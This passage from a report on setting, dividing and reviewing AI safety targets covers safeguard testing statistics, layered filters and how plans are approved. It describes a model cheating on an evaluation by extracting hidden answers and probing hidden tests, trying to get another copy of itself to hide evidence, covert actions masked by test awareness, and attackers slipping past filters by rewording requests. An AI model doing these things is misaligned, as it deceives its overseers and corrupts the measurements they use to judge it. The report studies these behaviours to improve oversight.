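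The developer in the hacking example needed safeguards that stop 99%, 99.5% or 99.9% of attempts, depending on the model. Showing this would take about 300, 600 or 3,000 trials, respectively, without a miss. A single miss in 600 trials would raise the upper bound on the miss rate from 0.5% to about 0.8%.

A filter that meets its target can easily fail such a test. One that misses 0.4% of attempts meets a 0.5% target but has only a 9% chance of getting through 600 trials without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 5,700. The team can build a filter with that much margin, or run thousands of trials and allow a few misses. It has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because 600 clean trials in a row are very weak evidence if the team kept testing until it got them and reported only those.

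The American Petroleum Institute wants its indicators to be statistically valid for the industry, a company or a single plant, which requires a minimum amount of data. If a plant has one serious leak every few years, its managers cannot tell from the leak count whether safety is improving.

### Why attacks are different

The rule of three works when the trials are independent and resemble the cases the company cares about. Tests by people trying to break a safeguard usually meet neither condition.

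Test prompts tend to be related. Testers might write 600 prompts by taking ten ideas and rewording each one sixty times. If the filter blocks one version of an idea, it may block all sixty. In the extreme case, where every version of an idea gets the same result, the team has in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26% instead of 0.5%.

Real attackers learn from each refusal what to try next, and once they find a method that works, they can reuse and share it. A filter could stop all 600 attacks on Monday and none on Tuesday because somebody posted a new method overnight. Since no single failure rate describes such a filter, a more useful indicator is how many hours skilled attackers need to get past it. If experts fail after 200 hours, the company has learned something about attackers with similar skill and time, but not about a group that can spend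 a year trying.

Attack tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, distinguishes stress tests, which deliberately use very unlikely situations, from estimates of how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use. A model that fails 20% of stress tests may fail far less often with ordinary customers, so it would be wrong to use that 20% to forecast yearly incidents.

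### How a counting rule changes the result

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR aimed to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

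The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it included programs in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR published the results under three different rules for scoring these attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
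|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each rule for scoring cheating has a problem. Counting it as failure may make the model look less capable than it is, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing models.

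Suppose a developer had promised stronger protections for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not need them under METR's standard rule, but would under either of the others. A company that picks the rule after seeing the results can decide whether the model crosses its threshold. It should write the rule down before the test, and say what it will do if the result depends on the rule as heavily as it did here. Treating the threshold as crossed would be the cautious choice.

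### What happens when people have to meet the number

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a later form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Around the same time, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a related idea, now known as Campbell's law. He argued that the more a social statistic matters to decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor.

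A safety score can rise without any gain in safety, even if nobody lies. Suppose a team has to stop 99% of a fixed set of 600 test attacks by June. The fastest way is to train the filter on those 600 attacks. The team then meets its target, but new kinds of attack are as likely to succeed as before. The company can make this harder by keeping the test attacks from the people who build the filter and replacing the attacks regularly. Baker and colleagues cite a US safety standard that warns of the same problem in industry, where companies that track only injuries come under pressure to "manage the numbers". Bonuses tied to an indicator add to that pressure.

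A wrong number can also go unchallenged for years because it looks like good news. BP's Cherry Point refinery reported no overdue inspections from 2000 to 2004. But in 2002 a BP audit team found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels there past their inspection dates. The panel's consultants later found more overdue inspections. Baker and colleagues questioned whether the refinery's data were valid but didn't accuse anyone of falsifying the data.

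*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared models' scores on AI safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, and found that many of the safety scores rose as capabilities did. A test of truthfulness, for example, may partly test whether a model knows the facts. The score may still describe something real, since a model that knows more makes fewer factual mistakes. But it is a poor target for a safety team, because a company could improve it just by training a larger model.

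Ren and colleagues studied models that are now well out of date. Measurement has since become harder in another way, because more capable models are better at noticing that they are being tested.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model can often detect from the material it is given that it is being evaluated, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. As a result, AI developers are increasingly in the position of a factory inspector who announces a visit in advance and so sees less than one who arrives unannounced.

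*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI and elsewhere, shows that a safety indicator can be affected by a model's awareness of being tested. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also reasoned more often about being in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions less likely. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A company with a target of 1% would have met it without knowing how the model behaves when it does not think it is being tested.

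In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They worry that more capable models could also use this awareness to get around oversight inside the company. They think current models still give researchers a chance to study the problem directly.

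Evaluation awareness also makes good news harder to interpret. METR found it fairly reassuring that OpenAI had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating and hiding misbehaviour, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model showed far fewer such faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. So a company that sees its count of detected misbehaviour fall from 40 to 2 doesn't know whether to celebrate. According to METR, telling the difference takes deep access to the developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't provide. (METR's own post needed OpenAI's approval, although METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.)

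One response is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that ordinary test suites can miss uses that might lead a new model to misbehave. Its method uses real traffic from earlier models to estimate how often the new one will misbehave after release. OpenAI tried this on several GPT-5-series models, using ChatGPT conversations from users who allow the company to use their data. It tracked 20 categories of unwanted behaviour, including lying about tools and producing prohibited sexual content.

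This is an improvement for common failures, and it gives the company a prediction to compare with what happens after release. It is much weaker for rare failures. If a behaviour doesn't appear in 100,000 simulated conversations, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 3 in 100,000, or up to 30,000 cases in a billion conversations. Past traffic also reflects what people asked of older models, and they may ask a more capable one to do different things. The paper describes traditional stress tests as crucial for rare, severe risks.

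### Checking an indicator before using it

Before a company sets a target for an indicator, the risk owner can write down what the indicator stands for, who can influence it, what would prove it wrong and how often it changes. The answers below are for two of the invented indicators.

| | Accounts that can copy the weights without a second approval | Share of 600 test attacks that the filter stops |
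|---|---|---|
| What it stands for | How easily one person could steal the model | How well the filter would stop real attackers |
| Who can influence it | Administrators, who could move the weights to a system that the program doesn't check | The filter team, if it can see the test attacks; the testers, through the attacks they choose |
| What would prove it wrong | A hired tester copies the weights alone while the count is zero | Investigators find successful attacks in real traffic far more often than the test implies |
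| How often it moves | Nightly | When the company changes the filter, the model or the attacks |

If nobody can explain how an indicator is connected to the harm, it probably measures activity. "Share of staff who have completed security training" often has this problem. HSE gives a similar example of a company that measures how many people have finished their induction, when it needs to know whether they can do a particular dangerous job.

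The people whose work an indicator measures will nearly always have some influence over its value, because it is partly meant to respond to what they do. They shouldn't also control the counting rule, the threshold and the test data. If they do, somebody else should repeat the measurement from time to time.

The company should look for evidence that an indicator is wrong on a set schedule, and treat finding it as a success. In 2002, BP's auditors found such evidence about an indicator at the Cherry Point refinery, but the refinery kept reporting zero for that indicator.

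How often an indicator should change depends on the decisions it informs. An annual figure doesn't help a company that releases a model every two months. A daily figure based on only a handful of cases will fluctuate and set off false alarms until people ignore it. An indicator that has stayed at 100% for a year may reflect an excellent control or a test that has become too easy, and running a harder test is the simplest way to find out which.

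## How one target is divided among teams

The hypothetical developer in the hacking example has a tolerance of 0.02 successful attacks a year and a way to test its safeguards. No single team can meet that target, because several products use the model and several teams run the safeguards. Leadership can hold every team to the same minimum standard, split the total allowed risk among them, or make each team responsible for one layer of protection.

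The right way to divide a target depends on how the harm happens. The economist Hal Varian illustrates this with a city's defences in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. If the city has one wall of uneven height, its safety may depend on the lowest point. If it has several walls, one behind another, only the highest may matter. In other cases, safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts.

| Method | Hazard it suits | Example | How to combine the teams' results |
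|---|---|---|---|
| Same minimum for every team | An attacker needs only one opening | Theft of the weights | Look at the worst team |
| Split allowance | Harm in different places adds up | Misuse of several products | Add up the expected events |
| One layer per team | An attack has to get past several controls | A request for help with hacking | Test all the layers together |

### The same minimum for every team

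Suppose six teams hold copies of the model's weights. If five of them require two approvals to copy the weights and the sixth requires one, a thief will go to the sixth, so the second approval at the other five gives the company very little extra protection.

Varian's analysis suggests that teams won't reach the right level of safety by themselves. When safety depends on the least careful party, nobody gains by taking more care than that party does, so the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone. Adding parties makes this worse because one of them is more likely to have very high costs. Varian shows that a legal standard of care, with liability for anyone who falls below it, can bring everyone up to the right level. A common minimum serves a similar purpose inside a company.

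However, a common minimum doesn't limit the total risk. If each of twelve copies has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year, the company has an 11% chance of losing at least one that year. Deleting six unneeded copies or halving the risk to all twelve would cut this to about 6%.

*The Weakest Link Fallacy* disputes the common saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link. It argues that good designers over-engineer secure systems so that they survive the failure of a part, as a plane survives the loss of an engine. That is a good reason to add layers, but the saying still holds for a raw copy of the weights on a forgotten disk, because no other layer protects it.

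### Splitting an allowance

The developer's model scores 75% on the hacking test, so without safeguards it would cause four successful attacks a year. Suppose it runs in a chat app, a coding agent and a service that other businesses build into their software. Leadership splits the allowance of 0.02 attacks by giving 0.008 each to the chat app and the coding agent, and 0.004 to the service.

| Product | Attacks per year with no safeguards | Allowance | Share the safeguards must stop |
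|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 0.8 | 0.008 | 99% |
| Coding agent | 2.4 | 0.008 | 99.67% |
| Business service | 0.8 | 0.004 | 99.5% |
| Total | 4 | 0.02 | 99.5% |

The chat app and the coding agent have the same allowance, but the coding agent attracts more dangerous attacks, so it can let through only a third as large a share of attacks. For all three products to stop 99.5% of attacks, leadership would have to set the allowance at 0.012 for the coding agent and 0.004 for each of the other two.

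Neither split is obviously fairer. On cost, Varian finds that when safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the total cost is lowest if the work is done by whoever can improve safety most cheaply. By that reasoning, the largest allowance should go to the product where stopping one more attack costs most. If leadership doesn't divide the work, his model predicts that the party with the most to gain relative to its costs will do all of it while the others free ride, and that party may not be the one that could do it most cheaply.

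Attackers can also move between products. If half of those who would have used the coding agent switch to the chat app, and the model helps them just as much there, the chat app's expected number of attacks without safeguards rises from 0.8 to 2 a year. Safeguards that stop 99% of them would then let through 0.02 attacks a year, which is the allowance for the whole company, even though the chat team has changed nothing. So leadership needs to revisit the split when attackers' habits change.

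### One layer per team

Each product can meet its allowance with several layers of protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". It values layers by multiplying the share of attacks each one misses, *m<sub>i</sub>* for layer *i*. If the layers fail independently, the product is the share of attacks that gets past all of them.

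Suppose post-training has taught the model to refuse most dangerous requests, but it still helps with 20%. A filter misses 10%, and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts misses 25%. Then:

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.005

Together, the layers let through 0.5% of attacks, so four attempted attacks a year would result in an average of 0.02 successful ones. Out of 1,000 attacks, the model would help with 200, the filter would miss 20 of those, and the monitor would miss 5 of the 20.

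But the filter and the monitor may both rely on the wording of requests. An attacker who describes a break-in as routine debugging could get past both. If the monitor misses everything that the filter misses, all 20 attacks get through instead of 5. That is 2%, or 0.08 attacks a year, four times the tolerance. The monitor still misses 25% of attacks overall, so the problem doesn't show up in its team's indicator.

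In the worst case, the model and the monitor both fail on every attack that the filter misses. The layers together then let through 10% of attacks, the same as the filter alone, so 0.4 attacks a year get through. This matches Varian's example of a city with several walls, where protection depends only on the highest wall.

Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten protections that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but in 10% of cases if they always failed together. They then compared seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that are easy to add to current training, including learning from human or AI ratings, shared almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai call this theoretical analysis exploratory.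 It identifies weaknesses that techniques might share but doesn't measure how often they fail together.

There are measurements for AI models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. With independent errors, this should have happened on less than one item in the whole test. The paper estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth using the average correlation between judges' errors, *ρ*, which was 0.391. For *k* judges, the usual formula is:

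effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Each additional judge helps less than the last. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if the errors stay positively correlated, the independent evidence a larger panel can provide has a ceiling. In this formula the ceiling is 1/*ρ*, so even a thousand such judges would provide less evidence than 2.6 independent ones. Misuse filters may be more or less correlated than these judges, but a developer shouldn't assume they are independent without checking.

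Buying the second filter from another supplier may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Two related Meta models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so over 99% of the time, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors.

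The developer can check whether its own layers fail independently by sending the attacks that one layer misses to the next. By the rule of three, showing directly that the three layers together let through less than 0.5% of attacks takes about 600 trials in which no attack gets through. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates can give a similarly low figure with less testing, since a few hundred attacks are enough for a rough estimate of each rate, but this method assumes that the layers fail independently.

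A weaker layer can also add more protection than a stronger one. Suppose the company replaces the monitor with one that misses 40% of attacks but fails independently of the filter. Together, the layers then let through 0.8% of attacks, down from 2%. Dung and Mai likewise recommend that researchers often favour techniques with unusual weaknesses over techniques that fail less often but under the same conditions as the others.

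### Combining the teams' figures

Leadership also needs one figure for the company, and an average can hide a dangerous gap. Suppose the company has 10,000 servers and wants all of them to require two approvals for access to the weights. Most teams have finished, and their servers make up 98% of the total. One team owns the other 2% and has finished 70% of them. The company reports:

98% × 100% + 2% × 70% = 99.4%

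A thief can still choose from 60 unprotected servers, all belonging to one team, even though this figure sounds nearly complete. The minimum across teams, 70%, is a much better measure of that problem.

Minimums have drawbacks too. A team with ten servers falls to 90% when one is faulty, while a team with 5,000 falls that far only when 500 are. The minimum also stays the same when every team except the worst one improves, so it is a poor measure of overall progress.

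A third option is to weight each team by its exposure, or its share of the danger. If the unfinished team stores the raw copies of the best model, it might attract half of all theft attempts. With that weighting, coverage is 85%. This is closer to what leadership wants to know, but the weights are guesses, and a team can improve its result by arguing for a smaller weight. Someone outside the teams should set the weights before the results come in.

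For misuse, the table of products already supplies the weights. Suppose the chat app and the business service each stop 99.9% of attacks and the coding agent stops 98.8%. The plain average is 99.53%, which seems to meet the target of 99.5%. Adding up the events gives a different result:

0.8 × 0.1% + 2.4 × 1.2% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 0.03 attacks a year

The company is about 50% over its tolerance, almost entirely because of the coding agent. An expected number of attacks is harder to misread than an average of percentages. For theft, it would be more useful for leadership to look at the worst team and the number of unprotected servers.

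### How engineers apportion risk

Aviation uses all three methods. The one-in-a-billion limit from Concorde is a split allowance, which regulators divided equally to avoid working out which failure conditions should get a larger share. It is also a common minimum, since every catastrophic condition has to meet it.

Less serious failures have looser limits. The FAA allows a failure about once in ten million flight hours if it could kill or seriously injure a small number of people, and about once in 100,000 if it significantly reduces safety margins. An AI developer could give a team a higher limit for small frauds than for attacks on hospitals, instead of counting both together as "misuse".

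Engineers then divide each limit among the parts of the system, as functional-safety engineers do for equipment such as the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Suppose the shutdown may fail at most once in every 100 times the plant needs it. It depends on a sensor, a computer and a valve, and it fails if any one of them fails. Their chances of failure add up, so the engineers might allow 0.3% for the sensor, 0.1% for the computer and 0.6% for the valve. If the best sensor they can buy fails 5% of the time, they can install two, either of which can trigger the shutdown. If the sensors fail independently, both fail only 0.25% of the time.

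They have to justify that "if". The FAA warns that independence may not exist in practice and describes three kinds of study to check for it:

- Engineers look at equipment installed close together, where one fault could damage its neighbours.
- They consider outside events that could affect several systems at once, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre.
- They look for shared mistakes in design, manufacturing or maintenance.

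In the 1980s, a Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami nearly crashed after losing oil pressure in all three engines, because mechanics had left the rubber seals off the newly installed oil plugs in each one. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses this case to show the limits of redundancy.

An AI developer can do the same three studies by checking whether its filter and monitor run on the same servers, whether one stolen administrator password would switch off both, and whether the same team trained both on the same examples.

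### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that dividing a target among parts can miss accidents in which every part works as it should. Dulac and colleagues describe one such accident, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft lowered its legs during descent, the movement produced false signals. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software treated them as one and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked correctly, but the designers had not accounted for how one would affect the other.

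The same can happen with people. Before the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry disaster, separate groups had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could be reasonable on its own, but nobody making one knew how it would combine with the others. Adding a backup doesn't help in such cases and can do harm. Engineers had added a piece of zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety. In 1966 it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

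An AI developer could easily have such an accident. Suppose the misuse prevention team has a target of reviewing every suspicious conversation within 24 hours, while the chat team has a target of deleting conversations after 12 hours to protect customers' privacy. Both teams report meeting their targets 100% of the time. But whenever a reviewer takes longer than 12 hours, the conversation has already been deleted and the attacker keeps the account.

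One response, in line with the framework of Campos and colleagues, is to name a risk owner for the shared hazard as well as for its parts. If that hazard is "someone uses our model to break into a hospital", its owner has a reason to read the chat team's deletion rule, while the head of the filter team has none as long as the filter works. The risk owner also needs enough authority to change another team's target, because otherwise they can only point out the problem.

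Another response is to test the whole system. A tester could open an account on a Friday evening, ask for help with a break-in and see whether anyone bans the account. Such a test would probably expose the conflict between the two deadlines, while separate tests of the chat app and the review team would not. Engineers who applied Leveson's approach to the US ballistic missile defence system found that its components worked well individually but had problems together.

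Leadership can also keep part of the allowance in reserve to cover errors in the estimates and unforeseen interactions. If it holds back 0.004 of the 0.02 attacks, the three products have to share 0.016, and the coding agent's safeguards must stop 99.73% of attacks instead of 99.67%. Someone has to be responsible for the reserve, because teams that miss their targets will ask for it.

These measures only partly answer Leveson. A test finds only interactions that somebody thought to try, and a reserve of 0.004 is too small to cover an unforeseen interaction that causes a full attack every year. Dulac and colleagues prefer to remove connections between parts where possible. They attribute the safety of air traffic control largely to this approach. Air traffic control divides the sky into separate sectors, strictly limits how controllers hand aircraft to each other, and keeps aircraft far enough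 apart for controllers to correct mistakes. In the example of the deleted conversations, the developer could copy suspicious conversations to a separate store with its own deletion date. The chat team could then change its deletion rule without affecting the reviewers.

### When every team uses the same model

Training a base model is expensive, so the chat app, the coding agent and the business service are likely to use versions of the same one. A change to that model can affect all of their indicators at once, and the developer can't easily remove this connection.

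Suppose post-training makes the model better at programming and therefore twice as useful to attackers. To stay within the same allowances, all three products must then halve the share of attacks that their safeguards fail to stop. The coding agent's safeguards, for example, must stop 99.83% of attacks instead of 99.67%. As a result, three teams that were meeting their targets can start missing them even if they changed nothing in their own products.

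A team that adapts the shared model for one product, such as a security testing tool, can't assume that other products using the model will be unaffected. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which researchers trained models on the single task of writing insecure code, and the models then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects.

Whenever a company modifies an approved aircraft, the FAA expects it at least to assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. Sometimes a short statement that the old assessment still holds is enough, and sometimes the company needs a new plan. An AI developer could require the same kind of assessment before any team changes the shared model, and have every product team rerun its tests on the new version. A product that fails could stay on the old model until its team improves the safeguards, but the company would then have to run both models.

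This works better if the company has recorded where each team's target came from. *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* recommends a complete record that traces high-level requirements down to the parts, with the reasons for each decision. For the chat app, the record would show that the 99% target is based on the assumption that the model would cause 0.8 attacks a year there without safeguards. When that assumption changes, someone can see at once that the target is out of date.

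A shared model also makes bad years worse. Expected events still add up the same way, but an attacker who gets past the model's refusals in one product can probably use the same method on the other two that week. The risk is greater if the developer also builds its filter from that model, or uses the model to write and test the filter's code. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when AI models from the same source build, defend and test software, they tend to share blind spots, so no stage is well placed to catch the resulting faults. The developer can reduce this risk by including a layer that doesn't depend on a language model's judgement, such as an identity check before a customer can use the coding agent on other people's systems.

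## How teams' local plans are written, reviewed and approved

Once leadership has divided the tolerance in the hacking example, the coding agent team knows that its safeguards must stop 99.67% of attacks. Before anyone starts, the team should settle in its local plan how it will reach that rate and how to handle the work that belongs to teams it doesn't control.

### What a plan has to contain

The nearest thing to an agreed minimum is clause 6.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) describes as the first international standard for an AI management system. The clause deals with "AI objectives". In the final draft, ISO/IEC (2023) defines an objective as a "result to be achieved" and accepts "target" as another word for it. The draft uses a common text that also underlies ISO's standards on quality and security. In the 2018 version of that text, ISO/IEC's *Annex SL*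 (2018), an organisation that plans how to achieve an objective has to determine:

- what it will do
- what resources this will take
- who is responsible
- when the work will be complete
- how it will evaluate the results

Cyberday's *AI objectives and planning to achieve them*, a software vendor's summary of the AI standard, lists the same five items and adds that each objective needs its own documented plan. The organisation must set objectives at every relevant level, and they must be measurable where practicable.

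A team's plan could meet all of these requirements while aiming to stop only 90% of attacks. As *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* points out, the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or the law. The company therefore has to base the target on its own risk tolerance.

A safety plan also needs a baseline, which is the indicator's value before the work starts, and should record who measured it and how. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether the plan requires a large improvement or none. The plan should also list what other teams must deliver first and whether those teams have agreed. It should include any exceptions the team wants, because a team that can't ask for one openly may leave an awkward system out of its count.

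It helps if each line of the plan also names the company target it serves. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) proposes such links for software that checks AI systems. In its example, a fairness ratio for credit decisions is 0.65, below the threshold of 0.80. The links lead from that failure to the planned remedy, then to the risk of gender discrimination, the objective and the policy. With similar links, an engineer could trace a failed test of the coding agent to the allowance of 0.008 attacks a year.

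### A plan on one page

Here is a plan the coding agent team might submit in March. As before, all the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Coding agent team |
|---|---|
| Company target | At most 0.02 successful attacks a year, with an allowance of 0.008 for this product |
| Team target | Safeguards stop at least 99.67% of attacks from 30 September |
| Baseline | 98.8%; in March the company's testers tried 3,000 new attacks and 36 got through |
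| Work | Check the identity of customers who want to use the agent on other people's systems, by 31 May; filter every command the agent runs as well as the customer's request, by 31 August |
| Resources | Four engineers for six months; 3% more computing per task |
| Person responsible | The head of the coding agent product, by name |
| Evaluation | In September the testers try 3,000 attacks that the team hasn't seen; the team passes if no more than four get through |
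| Dependencies | Misuse prevention supplies the command filter by 30 June (agreed); infrastructure gives the filter access to the agent's logs by 31 May (not agreed) |
| Exceptions | Forty business customers stay on an old version, with the old safeguards, until 31 December; they account for 5% of attacks |

A product exactly at its target would let through about ten attacks in 3,000, but to pass it must let through four or fewer. If the attacks are independent, this gives a product at or below its target level at most a 3% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, the team needs safeguards that stop about 99.92% of attacks. It should plan its work for that figure, and a reviewer should ask whether four engineers can reach it.

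The exception has a cost too. Without safeguards, this product would cause 2.4 attacks a year. During the exception, the old version stops 98.8% of its 5% share and the new one stops 99.67% of the rest:

2.4 × 5% × 1.2% + 2.4 × 95% × 0.33% ≈ 0.009 attacks a year

This is above the allowance of 0.008, so the plan should go back to the team for revision. The team could move the forty customers sooner, give the old version a less capable model, or raise the new version to 99.71% to make up the difference.

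The plan should also go back for revision because the infrastructure team hasn't agreed to provide the logs. The head of the coding agent team can't order them to do so, and the risk owner for hacking may not be able to either. An executive who controls both teams' budgets should therefore give final approval.

### Who sets the number and who chooses the work

The simplest method is for leadership to impose both the target and the work. This is quick and gives every team consistent instructions. But leadership may not know that the old version exists or that forty customers depend on it. A manager who had no chance to object in March can also use that as an excuse in September.

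Many technology companies use *objectives and key results* (OKRs), which Andy Grove developed at Intel in the 1970s and the investor John Doerr brought to Google in 1999. An objective states what a team wants to achieve, and a few measurable key results show whether it has. Teams usually propose some of their OKRs themselves. Google's published guidance separates "committed" OKRs, which a team must achieve in full, from "aspirational" ones, on which an average score of about 70% is normal. A safety target has to be committed because partial completion can leave serious gaps, such as an unsecured server that a thief can use.

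*Hoshin kanri*, which Japanese manufacturers developed in the 1960s, involves more negotiation. Senior managers propose a few major goals for the year. Each level below replies with the targets it could meet and how it would meet them, and the proposals pass up and down until they fit together. Practitioners call this exchange "catchball". The coding agent team might reply that it can reach 99.67% by December with four engineers, or by September with six. Infrastructure might say it can provide the logs in May only if it postpones a new data centre. Leadership then has to choose, knowing the staffing and delays each option would involve.

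Catchball takes time, and a stubborn team can use it to bargain down a target that protects people outside the company. For safety, it is probably better for leadership to set the tolerable risk and give teams a large say in the work, dates and resources. If no combination of these meets the target, leadership can limit the product instead of relaxing the target.

Research on goal-setting gives this arrangement some support. In the 1980s, the psychologists Miriam Erez and Gary Latham disagreed about whether people perform better when they help set their own goals. Erez had found that they do, while Latham had found that assigned goals work just as well. They designed a set of experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator, and published the results in 1988. Much of the disagreement was due to how the experimenters had assigned the goals. Erez's had given curt instructions,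 while Latham's had explained the reason for the goal and expressed confidence that people could reach it. With an explanation, assigned goals worked about as well as jointly set ones.

Later work suggests that participation helps partly because people share what they know about how to do the task. Howard Klein and colleagues pooled the results of many studies in 1999 and found that commitment matters more when the goal is hard. Most of this evidence comes from individuals, often students doing short tasks, so it is weak evidence about two departments competing for the same engineers. Still, it suggests that leadership should at least explain where a figure like 99.67% comes from.

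Leadership should also say whether it is open to changing its mind. Ziosi and colleagues note that risk standards distinguish communication, which spreads information, from consultation, which invites feedback that should influence the decision. A meeting where executives present a finished target is communication, even if they take questions at the end.

### National plans for European air traffic

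The Single European Sky, the EU's programme for managing air traffic across national borders, has for years combined common targets with mandatory local plans. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2024/1688* (2024) sets targets on safety, flight efficiency, delays and cost for the EU's members, Norway and Switzerland from 2025 to 2029.

The safety indicator measures how well each air traffic control provider manages safety, on a scale from A to D. It doesn't count accidents. By the end of 2029, every provider must reach at least these levels:

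| Area of safety management | Required level |
|---|---|
| Safety culture | C |
| Safety policy and objectives | C |
| Safety assurance | C |
| Safety promotion | C |
| Safety risk management | D |

Risk management has the higher requirement because the Commission relies on it to catch dangers from changes elsewhere, including pressure on the other targets. The conditions for reaching each level are also stricter than in the previous period, so a provider that held a C then may no longer qualify for one. The Commission warns that the two periods' values aren't directly comparable.

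Before setting the targets, the Commission published a range of possible values, held a meeting and ran an online survey for two months. A committee of national representatives still gave a negative opinion on the draft. An appeal committee gave no opinion, and the Commission adopted the targets anyway.

Each country then writes a plan with its own targets. The European Commission checks whether the plan is complete, then whether its targets are consistent with the common ones, according to *SES Performance and Charging Scheme*, a summary by the Performance Review Board, the expert body that advises the Commission. If the targets aren't consistent, the Commission asks the country to revise the plan or take corrective measures. National authorities report on performance by 1 June each year. The EU repealed the scheme's founding provisions in 2024 but kept them in force for the current period.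 The detailed rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/317* (2019), still apply in a version dated 2 November 2025.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2026/1032* (2026) describes how Greece's plan went from submission to approval. Greece submitted the plan on 1 October 2024 and an updated version six weeks later, after the completeness check. In May 2025 the Commission found the plan's targets for delays and cost inconsistent with the common targets. Greece sent a revised plan in August and updated it in October. The Commission accepted the targets on 23 April 2026, almost 16 months into the five-year period.

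Greece's new delay targets matched the Commission's reference values in every year. That passed the numerical check but didn't show that Greece could meet the targets. The Performance Review Board doubted that Greece's measures, mainly a new traffic management system and more controllers, would be enough. Greece had also not made some of the investments it planned for the previous period. The Commission accepted the targets "on balance" and told Greece to add further measures. An AI company's reviewers should likewise judge a team's planned work separately from its target, and check whether the team delivered its last plan.

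Reviewers can also ask for separate targets for the most important work. Greece added an indicator for whether it completes critical investments on time, and tied a financial incentive to that indicator.

The safety review looks less demanding. Austria planned to keep its provider at level B for "safety policy and objectives" until 2028 and reach level C only in 2029, and the European Commission (2025) found this consistent with the common target. For Italy, the Commission reasoned that providers need to reach the required levels only by the final year. That is a fair reading of the rule, but a plan that leaves all the improvement to the last year allows no time to correct a shortfall. An interim target for 2027 would give an earlier warning.

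### Rail targets based on each country's past

By contrast, the EU railway agency's *Common Safety Method on Common Safety Targets* states that the aim is to keep rail safety from getting worse in any member state and, in the longer term, for national performance to converge. Each country has *national reference values*, which are ceilings based on its own past record. Separate values cover passengers, employees, people at level crossings, trespassers and others, and one covers society as a whole.

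The method, set out in Commission Decision 2009/460/EC, adds deaths and serious injuries, counting each serious injury as a tenth of a death, and divides the total by a measure of traffic such as train-kilometres. The assessment then proceeds in steps. A country's reference value might be, for example, 20 weighted deaths per billion train-kilometres.

1. If last year's figure is 20 or less, the country passes. Suppose it was 23.
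2. ERA then takes an average over several years, which gives less weight to unusual years, and allows a margin of 20%. If the average is 22, the country passes, because the limit is now 24.
3. If the average were 26, ERA would check whether the country had also failed this step in recent years, and whether serious accidents had become significantly more frequent. Depending on the answers, it would report a "possible" or a "probable" deterioration.

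These steps keep a railway from being judged unsafe because of one terrible crash when it is otherwise as safe as before. They also make the method slow to react.

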